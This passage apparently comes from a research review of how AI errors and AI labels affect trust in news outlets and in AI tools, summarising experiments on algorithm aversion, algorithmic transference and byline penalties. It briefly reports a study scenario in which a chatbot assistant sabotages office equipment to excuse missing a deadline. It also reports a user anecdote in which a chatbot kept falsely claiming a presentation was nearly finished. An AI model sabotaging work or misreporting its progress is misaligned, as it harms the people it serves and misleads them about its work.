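| Media made an honest mistake | 3.05 | 2.65 |
| Media lied on purpose | 3.14 | 2.75 |

People who read about mistakes or lies intended to use traditional news less than people who read about accurate reporting, but the difference between them and the festival group was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gap between the accurate and mistaken versions comes from the high score after the accurate one. The experiment may therefore be better evidence that hearing about good journalism attracts people than that hearing about bad journalism drives them away.

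The results for social media were similar, except that people who read about honest mistakes on social media also intended to use it less for news than the festival group did. Political views and prior trust in the media made no clear difference to any of these results.

People who read that traditional media had got the crisis wrong, whether by accident or on purpose, intended to use AI for news less than the festival group did. Rasul and colleagues call this contagious cynicism: distrust of one source spreads to others, including those not involved in the error.

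The averages do not support this explanation very well. If cynicism about the media had put people off AI, those who read about accurate reporting should have been the least affected, yet they had the lowest intended use of AI. The social media versions do not fit well either. Honest mistakes reduced intended use of AI, but deliberate lies, which should make people more cynical, had no clear effect. Perhaps any story about the media and a health crisis makes people more cautious about AI than a story about a harvest festival does.

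The study is still useful evidence against the idea that readers who lose faith in newspapers will move to chatbots. But it measured intentions after a single story that blamed "the media" as a group, so it could not show whether people would hold one newspaper's error against another.

### Threats from outside and errors from within

Outside threats seem most likely to help an established outlet when its readers already trust it and can see that someone else is to blame. SZ's subscribers were in that situation, and Thorson's participants also had a culprit in mind. A warning about AI that gives people no outlet to turn to may just make them more suspicious, as it seems to have done in the Netherlands. Any benefit may also go to a few strong brands while trust in journalism as a whole declines.

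An outlet's own AI error undermines readers' reason for turning to it. In the model, readers value a trustworthy newspaper because they believe it keeps out most fakes, and an invented quotation in its pages is evidence that it does not. Suppose readers in the invented example believe the newspaper keeps out nine-tenths of the damage, and then an error convinces them that it keeps out only half. Its share of their attention falls from 85% to 73%, which is lower than before AI fakes existed. When people worry more about fakes, an outlet gains more from a reputation for catching them and has more to lose by publishing one.

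An AI error makes competing outlets look better by comparison if readers blame only the newsroom that published it, but if they assume that other papers use the same tools under the same time pressure, they trust those papers less too. AI errors may encourage that assumption more than a reporter's mistake does, because many newsrooms buy similar software and the same syndicated supplements.

A German scandal that did not involve AI shows how doubts can spread. In December 2018 the news magazine Der Spiegel revealed that its award-winning reporter Claas Relotius had invented much of his work. Fehrle, in *The Relotius Scandal*, recalls a public debate about the credibility of journalism in general, since the magazine's large fact-checking department had checked every article and still missed the fraud. Relotius had also published fabrications elsewhere, so editors at other outlets had to admit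 that the same thing could have happened to them. Fehrle, who served on the commission investigating the case, believes the magazine's reputation suffered no lasting damage, partly because a new editor-in-chief chose to be open about the case. This is an insider's impression, and she offers no figures on trust or circulation.

A newspaper could test how far distrust spreads by emailing a random half of its subscribers an accurate article about a real AI error at a competitor, and the other half an unrelated article. If readers blamed only the competitor, they should trust their own paper at least as much as before and keep their subscriptions. If they blamed journalism as a whole, their trust in their own paper and in other named outlets should also fall.

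## Whether one AI error lowers trust in AI generally

Because the New York Times did not name the AI tool behind its false Poilievre quotation, a reader might trust all such tools less, including those that had no part in the error.

No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI error in a news story lowers trust in AI generally. The closest studies concern welfare payments, office sabotage, maths problems and parenting advice, so applying their findings to news takes some guesswork.

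### Trust in the system that failed

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm that outperforms a human. In the largest of its five studies, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first watched a statistical model make ten forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Everyone then staked a bonus of up to $1 on either the model's next forecast or their own. The model's errors were about half the size of people's, yet those who had seen its forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. They also had less confidence in it, rating it about 3.35 out of 5, compared with 3.68 in the other group. Seeing their own larger errors did not clearly lower people's confidence in themselves.

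This is a reaction to disappointment, not a fixed dislike of machines. Participants who had not yet seen the model at work trusted it more than they trusted themselves. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no general preference for human answers among people evaluating answers to economic questions.

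Dietvorst and colleagues asked people only about the model they had watched, so their studies don't show whether someone who loses confidence in one algorithm also loses confidence in others.

### From one AI system to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung, in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), addressed that question in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people in total. All the studies concerned government services, not news. In one, 205 Americans read an article, based on a real report, about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

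People expected Kentucky's algorithm to fail more than they expected Kentucky's employee to. The same pattern appeared in other services.

| Service in the story | People | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks (technology workers only) | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
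| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Aid to poor families | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalise one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalise one person's failure to other people. With a gap of 0.35, if we picked one reader of each story at random, the reader of the algorithm story would expect another failure more strongly about 60 times in 100.

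Their explanation is that AI systems seem more alike than people do. Psychologists have long found that people see members of their own group as varied and members of other groups as alike, and few people count algorithms as part of their own group. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work at 5.60 out of 7 and the similarity of people doing it at 4.46. Perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. People who did well on a 16-question quiz about AI generalised as much as those who did badly.

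But participants rated how similar the algorithms were after predicting the next failure, so some may have called them similar to justify their predictions. Another study gives better evidence. Some of its 403 participants read that different states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Participants who didn't read this gave the next algorithm 5.28 and the next person 4.39. Those who did gave them 4.64 and 4.45, and the gap between those two ratings could easily be due to chance.

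Human oversight had a similar effect. When the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, the expected chance of failure was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person alone. Oversight may reassure newspaper readers less. The failing algorithm in the story had no human supervisor, so adding one looked like a remedy, whereas neither the reporter nor the editors caught the Poilievre quotation.

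Transference was also stronger among people who felt uneasy about new technology in general, and Longoni and colleagues could not detect it among those who felt comfortable.

### What the government studies leave open

The main weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure. Without a group that read about no failure, the ratings cannot show how much the story raised people's expectations of another one. People may already have thought that algorithms are worse than civil servants at calculating benefits. The study with the different contractors makes this less likely, because people who distrusted algorithms in general should have continued to do so after learning that they differ. But that message was emphatic, and some participants may simply have given the answer it suggested.

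Transference also explains only part of the wider harm. People who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for a benefit or service themselves, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. In a study about monitoring child abuse, they also trusted a police department that used an algorithm less than one that used a person (2.52 compared with 4.02 out of 7). Expecting another failure accounted for about a quarter of these differences. Much of the rest may come from a dislike of letting software make such decisions, which people could have felt without reading about any failure.

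The effect could be stronger or weaker in news than in benefits. News errors rarely cause anyone to lose something as important as home care, and a reader who dislikes one source can choose another. The algorithms in the stories also had no names, while many readers know ChatGPT and Gemini as separate products. Those names should make AI systems seem less interchangeable, unless the outlet refers only to "AI".

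In one of the studies, after a failure in calculating benefits, participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). For news, this suggests that an AI error at one paper would hurt trust in AI more than trust in rival papers. But participants assumed that people had caused the brand's failure, so the study did not test a company that failed because of its AI.

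### The AI double standard

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested spillover after deliberate wrongdoing and included the comparison group that the government studies lacked. Participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and many colleagues got into trouble. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

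In the first experiment, 720 people judged the assistant, then chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal and judged all AIs and all humans. The table shows how prone to immoral acts they rated each group, from 1 to 7.

| Assistant in the story | Group that people judged | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
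| Chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AI named Ezal | All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Human named Ezal | All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One chatbot's sabotage made people think worse of chatbots in general. One human assistant's sabotage had a similar effect on views of human assistants, and the difference between the two effects narrowly missed statistical significance. For the broader groups of "all AIs" and "all humans", only the AI's behaviour worsened people's views of the whole group, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard.

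The name describes how people's views changed better than it describes the views themselves. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally. People also have a lifetime of experience with humans and much less with AI, so one bad human assistant teaches them almost nothing about humans in general. One bad AI assistant would change their view of AI more, even if they had no prejudice against machines.

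The first experiment is the closer parallel for news. A reader who learns that a chatbot invented a quotation would naturally compare chatbots with journalists rather than with all of humanity, so the spillover to the two groups might be similar. This conflicts somewhat with the government studies, in which people generalised less from one official to another. People may infer more about a type of worker from deliberate sabotage than from a miscalculation. Sabotage is also a poor model of an AI error, since a language model that makes up a quotation is not trying to avoid work.

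### Failing at something easy

Some errors damage trust in AI more than others because people judge them as if a person had made them. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) starts from how people judge one another. More able people are more likely to solve any given problem, and everyone is more likely to solve an easy problem than a hard one, so failing at an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing at a hard one. This reasoning works for humans but not for a machine that has difficulty with different problems.

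ChatGPT, running on the now outdated GPT-3.5, solved 82% of 414 school maths problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard, but study participants expected it to do worse on the hard ones.

Each participant then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their estimate of its chances on another. Failures on easy problems lowered the estimates more than failures on hard ones. The slope that Dreyfuss and Raux calculated implies a difference of about five percentage points between the easiest and hardest problems. This difference is modest for a single answer, but all of it was unwarranted, because the difficulty of the first problem did not help predict how well ChatGPT would do on the next one.

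Getting the date wrong in a news summary is a failure at an easy task. A journalist who gets the day of the week wrong seems too careless to trust with a complicated court case, and a reader may judge an AI assistant the same way. How much the reader should distrust the assistant depends on what caused the error. If it found an old article, as happened with the answers that named a dead pope, the reader has good reason to doubt its other answers about recent events but much less reason to doubt its summary of an article the reader supplies.

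An invented quotation looks even worse if the reader judges it by human standards. Copying someone's words takes no skill, so a reporter who makes them up seems dishonest, which would cast doubt on everything else the reporter wrote. A language model does not intend to deceive, so the reader is right to distrust its other quotations but wrong to treat the error as proof of bad character. Users' comments in *Who's Sorry Now* suggest that they find invention worse, since 18% expressed distrust after a chatbot made something up, compared with 9% after an ordinary factual mistake.

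In the BBC and Ipsos workshops, people blamed the tool for wrong dates but blamed the named news source for distortions of meaning. Small, silly errors may therefore reduce trust in AI the most, even though they do little harm to anyone's understanding of the news.

Judging AI by human standards can also produce too much trust. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned maths problems to humans or an AI and saw the results. The AI was better at problems that people find hard and worse at those they find easy. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when it was a nameless "black box". Chatbots that write like journalists probably encourage both too much trust and too little.

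Doubts can also spread from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans used a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was 30% accurate at checking grammar, 60% at planning a trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For every 10 points higher that participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. By the same logic, an assistant that gets the news wrong may also lose some trust as a travel planner.

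*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) examined unrelated algorithms instead of unrelated tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, it found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use the others.

### One error and two beliefs about AI

How much one error should lower trust in AI generally depends on whether AI systems have the same faults. Suppose a reader thinks an assistant is equally likely to be good, with errors in 5% of its answers, or poor, with errors in 20%. She therefore expects errors in 12.5% of its answers. She then asks assistant A about her own town and catches an error.

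Poor assistants make errors four times as often as good ones, so the chance that A is poor rises from 50% to 80%. Her new expected error rate for A is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%.

She has never used assistant B. If she believes that assistants are either all good or all poor, because companies build them in the same way from similar data, her estimate for B should rise just as much. If she believes that their faults are unrelated, her estimate for B should not change.

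| | Expected errors from A | Expected errors from B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| After it, if assistants share their faults | 17% | 17% |
| After it, if their faults are unrelated | 17% | 12.5% |
| After it, if she thinks both equally likely | 17% | 14.75% |

Real people would probably change their estimates less than this. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants adjusted theirs in the right direction but only about half as far as probability theory implies. A cautious reader might raise her estimate for A to about 15% and hardly change her view of B.

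Neither belief is quite right for news. In the EBU test, the assistants had accuracy problems at similar rates, so an error by one was a reason to doubt the others. But their sourcing quality varied widely, and Suzgun and colleagues later found large differences in accuracy too. Longoni and colleagues call transference overgeneralising because government agencies use separately built systems. But a newsroom's tool and a public chatbot may run on the same model, which makes generalising from one to the other more reasonable.

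In this example, trust could also recover, but only if the reader keeps asking A questions. Eight correct answers in a row would bring her estimate back to about where it started.

### When algorithms are the usual method

People may judge an algorithm's error harshly partly because using algorithms is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this with 1,199 Americans across two studies. In one, participants read about a college that tested its admissions process on old applications from 30 students who had failed to graduate. Either an admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of them. Participants also read that one of the two methods was the usual one: colleges had relied on it for ten years, 85% of them used it, and the system depended on it.

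When humans usually did the task, people rated the algorithm's error 5.01 and the officer's 4.23 on a scale of seriousness from 1 to 6. When algorithms usually did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, mainly because people judged the officer's error more harshly. A second study, about testing loudspeakers for defects, had a similar result.

Participants' choices changed far more than their ratings. With humans as the usual method, 55% still recommended the officer after the error, while 11% recommended the algorithm after the same error. With algorithms as the usual method, 18% recommended the officer and 19% the algorithm. In the loudspeaker study, the preference reversed, and 31% recommended the algorithm that had failed while 7% recommended the human. Participants had read that the system depended on the algorithm, so they may have recommended it because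 they thought it too costly to replace, not because they forgave the error. Tariq and colleagues did not preregister the studies.

Readers probably still see human reporting as the norm for news, which would count against an AI tool that makes an error in a newspaper. If AI drafting becomes routine, the same error may do less to persuade people that newsrooms should give up AI, even if they consider it nearly as serious as they do now. Chatbot users already expect answers to come only from AI.

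Trust in AI may also hold up when a human presents the work. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged human experts who worked with AI support. When the expert made a mistake, trust in the expert fell, but trust in the AI did not change detectably. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, and they could have missed a smaller loss of trust in the AI. The result fits the New York Times case, in which the editors blamed the reporter.

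### Whether people stop using AI

Most of these results, including the 11-point shift in the BBC and Ipsos study, come from questions people answered soon after they learned of a failure. Their answers may not predict how they will use AI. Weekly use of chatbots for news is growing even though few people trust the news chatbots give. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 15% of users said they would change how they use AI after it made something up, but nobody checked whether they did.

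People also misdescribe their own caution. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they verified everything a language model wrote had accepted its summaries without question. The study observed people only once and recommends research that follows users over time. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed people over time after they noticed an error by a news assistant.

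The nearest substitute is a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. They showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. For half of the parents, the useless answers were misunderstandings a person might have made, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger ones, such as advice on baby food brands in reply to the same question.

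The strange answers lowered trust 75% more than the understandable ones, although other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. When parents were offered a free link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen the strange answers chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen the strange answers asked the chatbot a question, compared with 3.3% of the others.

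The choice of link is solid evidence, but the difference in later use is based on about six people compared with fifteen. Everyone saw two bad answers, so the experiment shows that the kind of error matters but not how much making any errors reduces a chatbot's use. It also tracked only Dewey, so parents who avoided it may have used ChatGPT instead.

Regular users seem much harder to put off. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits between April and June 2025. Errors, even ones with serious consequences, did not noticeably change how people used AI if they felt it made them more capable. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her it was nearly done, then failed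 ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot.

A medical student in the same study laughed off an invented figure in investment advice. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A survey would record low trust for someone like him, and an error would change neither his answer nor his habits.

The sample included only daily users, so it left out anyone an error had driven away and makes this loyalty look more common than it is. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells such a chatbot. Few of the examples involve news, where an error is easier to miss than an unfinished presentation and people gain less by continuing to use the chatbot.

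The two studies are compatible if errors deter newcomers more than regular users. The parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's study were deciding whether to try an unfamiliar chatbot after seeing only five of its answers, while the people Beacock and colleagues studied had months of useful experience to weigh against one failure. Most people do not get news from chatbots, so they are more like the parents. If a widely reported error puts them off, they will not see the later correct answers that might have changed their minds.

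## How an AI label affects trust when nothing has gone wrong

An AI error also reveals that the outlet uses AI, which can lower trust by itself. Researchers isolate this effect by showing people the same accurate story with and without an AI label, or under an AI's byline and a journalist's. Any drop in ratings for the AI version is a label penalty, which measures the distrust an outlet faces for using AI openly, before it makes any mistake.

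### The early experiments

Before ChatGPT, outlets were already using software to turn data into short reports on the weather, earthquakes or company results, and researchers were testing how readers judged those reports. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, a German study, describes the findings as inconsistent. In some experiments people found the automated texts less credible than human ones, in others they saw no difference, and in a few they found the automated texts more credible or more objective. The differences were mostly small. Readers also have little reason to doubt a weather forecast, so such studies are a weak guide to how they would judge political news.

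*News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large experiments on generative AI, with 4,034 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of real headlines about Covid-19, half true and half false, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the first experiment, each participant saw headlines from either a "human reporter" or an "AI reporter", and the AI byline lowered ratings by 0.08 points. In the second, everyone saw both bylines, and the gap grew to 0.15 points. These differences equal about 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations. The paper prints them as 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, which makes them look far larger than they are.

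The AI byline lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it made people more sceptical without making them better at telling the two apart. When participants in the first experiment rated their trust in each kind of reporter, AI reporters scored 2.57 out of 5 and human reporters 3.30. This gap of nearly 0.8 standard deviations is about ten times the gap in the headline ratings. People who say they distrust AI reporters may still believe most of what appears under an AI byline.

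Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, investigated the reason for the penalty in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, Americans rated 16 news stories, each with either its original headline or one that ChatGPT had written from the article. Without labels, they rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate on a six-point scale. An AI label lowered those ratings by 0.21 points. Ratings fell similarly for human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated. Labeling a headline as false lowered ratings about three times as much, so people did not take the AI label to mean "false".

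The second experiment, in the United States and the United Kingdom, varied what people believed the label meant. A label without an explanation lowered ratings by 0.10 points, and one explaining that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article lowered them by 0.08. The drop disappeared when participants read that AI had only polished a journalist's text or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Readers apparently assume that a label without an explanation means AI did everything.

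This account has some gaps. Among the Americans, only the mildest explanation led to clearly better ratings than no explanation. The description of full automation also combined choosing the topic with writing the article, so the experiment cannot show which one bothered people. But the account fits the earlier result, because Longoni and colleagues had told their participants that AI reporters work with "limited to no human intervention". Their experiments therefore measured reactions to almost fully automated news, and most newsrooms don't use AI that way.

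### The same article from a less trusted outlet

A headline experiment cannot test whether an AI label also reduces trust in the outlet. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon showed each of 1,483 American adults one of three real articles from HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up whose software picks and writes news stories by itself. The articles covered the film Barbie, a summit of the BRICS countries, and the criminal investigation of President Biden's son Hunter. All appeared under the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Some participants saw a label above the text saying that AI had produced it, some saw a list of links at the end to the reports the software had drawn on, and others saw both or neither.

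People who saw an AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.9 among people who saw no label. The drop is about 0.17 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the CBC's loss of trust in the experiment on its retracted ISIS story. Yet the two groups rated the article's accuracy and fairness almost identically, so participants seem to have thought less of the outlet for publishing news made with AI, whatever the quality of the article.

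The AI label made no difference to people who distrust the news, though Toff and Simon had expected them to welcome AI as an improvement on journalists. Trust fell mainly among those who trusted the news most and those who did well on a four-question quiz about how journalists work. Someone who knows that reporters phone their sources and editors check copy has a clearer idea of what may be missing when software writes the story.

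The CBC's retraction followed the same pattern, so a newspaper's most loyal readers may react most strongly to both labels and errors. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Toff and Simon's sample was younger, better educated and more liberal than the American public. It may have included too few distrustful people to detect a favourable reaction among them.

The list of sources largely prevented the label from lowering trust, though it did not clearly raise trust in the outlet overall (5.8 with the list and 5.6 without). Readers who see a label may wonder where the AI got its facts, and the list shows them. An outlet could not do this for original reporting, which has no earlier articles to link to.

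The measured loss of trust may be too small, since the name Intelligent Press could have made people suspect AI even without a label. Of the people who saw no label and left a comment, 19% mentioned AI. But the label described software that needs no human prompting, so an outlet whose journalists merely use AI would probably lose less trust.

Over 80% of the participants said that news organisations should tell readers when they use AI. Toff and Simon describe a "dilemma of AI disclosure", in which the public wants this disclosure but trusts outlets less when they provide it.

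### A penalty that stays mostly with the story

These experiments recruited people who had signed up to answer online surveys for money. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample, 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses. In mid-2024, the participants read an article about universal basic income on a page designed to look like the BBC News website. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report.

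The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy, but not their support for it, and their concern about misinformation in online news did not change. Altay and Gilardi likewise found that their labels had no detectable effect on trust in news or in journalists, or on the ratings of unlabelled headlines in the same set.

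A label on one story therefore seems to have little effect on trust beyond that story. In the Dutch experiment, by contrast, alarming articles about AI lowered trust in journalism. The results may differ because a label mentions AI without describing it as a threat. A label also doesn't report an error, so these results don't show that the damage from an actual AI error would be limited to one story.

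Half of the British participants first read a short text about generative AI, which said that news outlets had begun to use it. Reading it made the penalty smaller, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to deepen the suspicion. The published estimates imply a loss of about 0.24 points among people who had not read the text and 0.08 among those who had. Part of the penalty may therefore come from surprise, which should fade as people get used to AI in the news. In a mid-2024 survey that Wang and colleagues cite, only 58% of people in the UK had heard of ChatGPT. But as people become more familiar with AI, they will also see more stories about invented quotations, which could increase the penalty again.

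The design does not rule out another explanation. A page that looks like the BBC's but credits ChatGPT is odd, and some people may have rated it lower because they doubted that it came from the BBC.

### When readers judge the text without a label

An AI label could reasonably lower trust if AI articles read worse and the label merely alerted people to that. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) tested the text alone, before readers knew who had written it. They gave 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland two excerpts of up to 150 words about Swiss politics. One group read excerpts from articles by the public broadcaster SRF, another read versions rewritten by ChatGPT, and a third read articles that ChatGPT composed from only the original headline and opening summary.

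The three groups gave almost the same ratings for credibility, readability and expertise, and an equivalence test ruled out gaps larger than 0.2 points on the five-point scales. People rated the excerpts before they learned about the AI, so the study did not test whether an AI label lowers trust, although it is sometimes taken as evidence that labels don't.

The result is more troubling for the detection of errors. ChatGPT wrote the articles from a headline and a summary, so any further detail had no reporting behind it, yet readers found them as credible as the broadcaster's own. Readers cannot rely on how an article reads to notice an AI error, so they need a label or a correction.

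After giving their ratings, the participants learned how their excerpts had been produced. Those who had read AI versions were then more willing to continue reading than those who had read the originals, by 0.57 points for the rewritten articles and 0.70 for the generated ones. Gilardi and colleagues attribute this to curiosity, and people may well have wanted to look for signs of AI. The disclosure did not clearly change participants' willingness to read AI-generated news in future.

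### When an AI byline makes news seem fairer

Some experiments have found an advantage for AI labels. Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that a machine has no opinions and must therefore be objective. In a 2014 Dutch study that Altay and Gilardi describe, journalists preferred articles with a human byline, while other people tended to prefer the same articles with a computer byline.

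People with strong views often see even balanced coverage as biased against their side. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,197 Americans read the same USA Today article on American gun laws, with three arguments for regulation and three against. The byline named a journalist, an AI called JAMIE, or both. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far the author seemed to take a side. They rated JAMIE lower than the journalist, by 0.53 points in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The shared byline made no clear difference on average.

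The AI byline helped only among people with negative or moderate views of AI. The researchers suggest that these people had expected an AI to write something worse and were pleasantly surprised. The researchers had predicted the opposite result and came up with this explanation afterward, but the result appeared in both experiments.

These findings conflict less with the label penalty than they seem to. One of the questions was whether the author opposed gun regulation, and people may doubt that software can oppose anything but still expect it to get its facts wrong. Both experiments also took place between September and November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot or heard that chatbots make things up. The researchers excluded everyone who misremembered the byline, about a fifth of recruits. If the people who forgot JAMIE differed from those who forgot the journalist, the remaining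 groups were no longer fully comparable.

### Readers who expect AI to be wrong

If the penalty reflects an expectation of errors, it should be largest among people who think AI often gets things wrong. *AI in the newsroom*, the German study of a fictional outlet, tested this. Its participants first said how much they agreed that generative AI produces information that later turns out to be false. After some unrelated questions, they read a short description of the outlet.

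The outlet scored 4.29 out of 7 for trust when journalists wrote its articles and 3.87 when AI did. The gap was significantly wider among people who expected AI to spread false information. It did not depend on how divided people thought the country was or whether they felt most people shared their opinions.

This is the closest available evidence linking the errors people expect to lower trust. The researchers asked about these expectations before describing the outlet, so the description cannot have caused them. But the researchers did not assign the expectations at random, and people who expect AI to be wrong may also worry about journalists' jobs or simply dislike the technology. Any of these attitudes could widen the gap. A firmer test would show a random half of the participants a real AI error at another organisation, then measure everyone's trust in a new outlet that uses AI.

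The participants were also less willing to put up with advertising from the AI outlet (2.98 compared with 3.43 out of 7), which could cost a free news site money. They were no less willing to pay for it, but hardly anyone wanted to pay for either outlet, so willingness to pay could not have dropped much.

### Why the results differ

The penalties look more alike on a common scale. Altay and Gilardi compare experiments by dividing each drop by the number of points on that experiment's rating scale. The table also applies their method to the later studies, including one by Waddell described below.

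| Experiment | What people saw | What they rated | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, one byline each | headlines | accuracy | 1.9% |
| Longoni and colleagues, both bylines | headlines | accuracy | 3.6% |
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | headlines | accuracy | 3.7% |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | headlines | accuracy | 2.0% |
| Toff and Simon | full article | trust in the outlet | 3.6% |
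| Wang and colleagues | full article | accuracy | 3.3% |
| Waddell | full article | credibility | 2.9% |
| *AI in the newsroom* | description of an outlet | trust in the outlet | 6.0% |

The German penalty is the largest, probably because those participants had no article to read. They judged only the idea of an outlet whose content comes from AI, while participants in the other experiments could also judge a headline or text. A label on one story at a familiar newspaper should matter less than in either situation because readers know much else about the paper, but none of these experiments tested a real outlet's own readers.

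People also seem to react more strongly to an AI label when they can compare AI and human work. The gap was larger when Longoni and colleagues showed everyone both bylines. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of online book reviews, describes related research in which people penalised AI texts when they believed that only some of the texts came from AI, as is now the case with news.

The penalty may be larger for political news. The German participants marked the AI outlet down more for covering politics than for covering entertainment. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels made headlines seem less credible whatever the topic, but reduced people's willingness to share them only when they were political. Toff and Simon found little difference between their three stories, though they had too few readers of each story to measure a difference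 well.

The effect of an AI label also depends on which quality readers are asked to rate. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, had 820 Americans read an article about the weather or the stock market under the byline of either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or an "algorithm reporter", then rate it on eleven qualities. Readers rated the algorithm's article as significantly less authentic and less trustworthy. The byline made no statistically significant difference to the other nine ratings, which included accuracy, believability, fairness and bias.

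The difference in authenticity (4.64 compared with 5.07 out of 7) is too large to be a fluke, even with eleven separate questions. It also shows a weakness in the common message credibility scale, which averages ratings for "accurate", "authentic" and "believable". About 70% of the drop on that scale came from "authentic" alone. A reader might reasonably call a machine's article inauthentic without doubting any of its facts, so a study that reports only the average can make dislike of machine authorship look like disbelief.

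Some of the trust penalty for an AI label may have nothing to do with expected errors. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether they did so voluntarily or because a rule required it. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, this was because using AI seemed less legitimate. If readers object to AI on principle, a perfect accuracy record will not remove the whole penalty.

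A label can affect only readers who notice it. Before the experiment began, Waddell told a random half of his participants whether a human or an algorithm had written the article. About 98% of them later remembered the author correctly. Without this notice, no more than 53% did, and the byline had no detectable effect on credibility. An experiment with a small byline and no instructions can find "no effect" because half of the participants didn't notice the byline. This may explain some null results, such as Li and Yang's finding, cited in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), that an AI label made no significant difference.

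Attention probably doesn't fully explain the result. Among participants who received the notice, the algorithm's article scored 0.53 points lower for trustworthiness. About half of the other participants remembered the byline, so if only noticing it mattered, that group should have shown about half that gap. Waddell's averages imply that they showed almost none. The margin of error is wide enough that this could be chance, but the notice may also have led participants to guess that the study was about authorship and answer accordingly.

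Real news sites don't announce the byline in advance, so many readers will miss a small AI label. The trust penalty is probably smaller in daily use than in experiments that draw attention to the label. News of an AI error, like Waddell's notice, makes it clear to readers that the outlet uses AI. Those who missed every earlier label may then react to the error and the use of AI at once.

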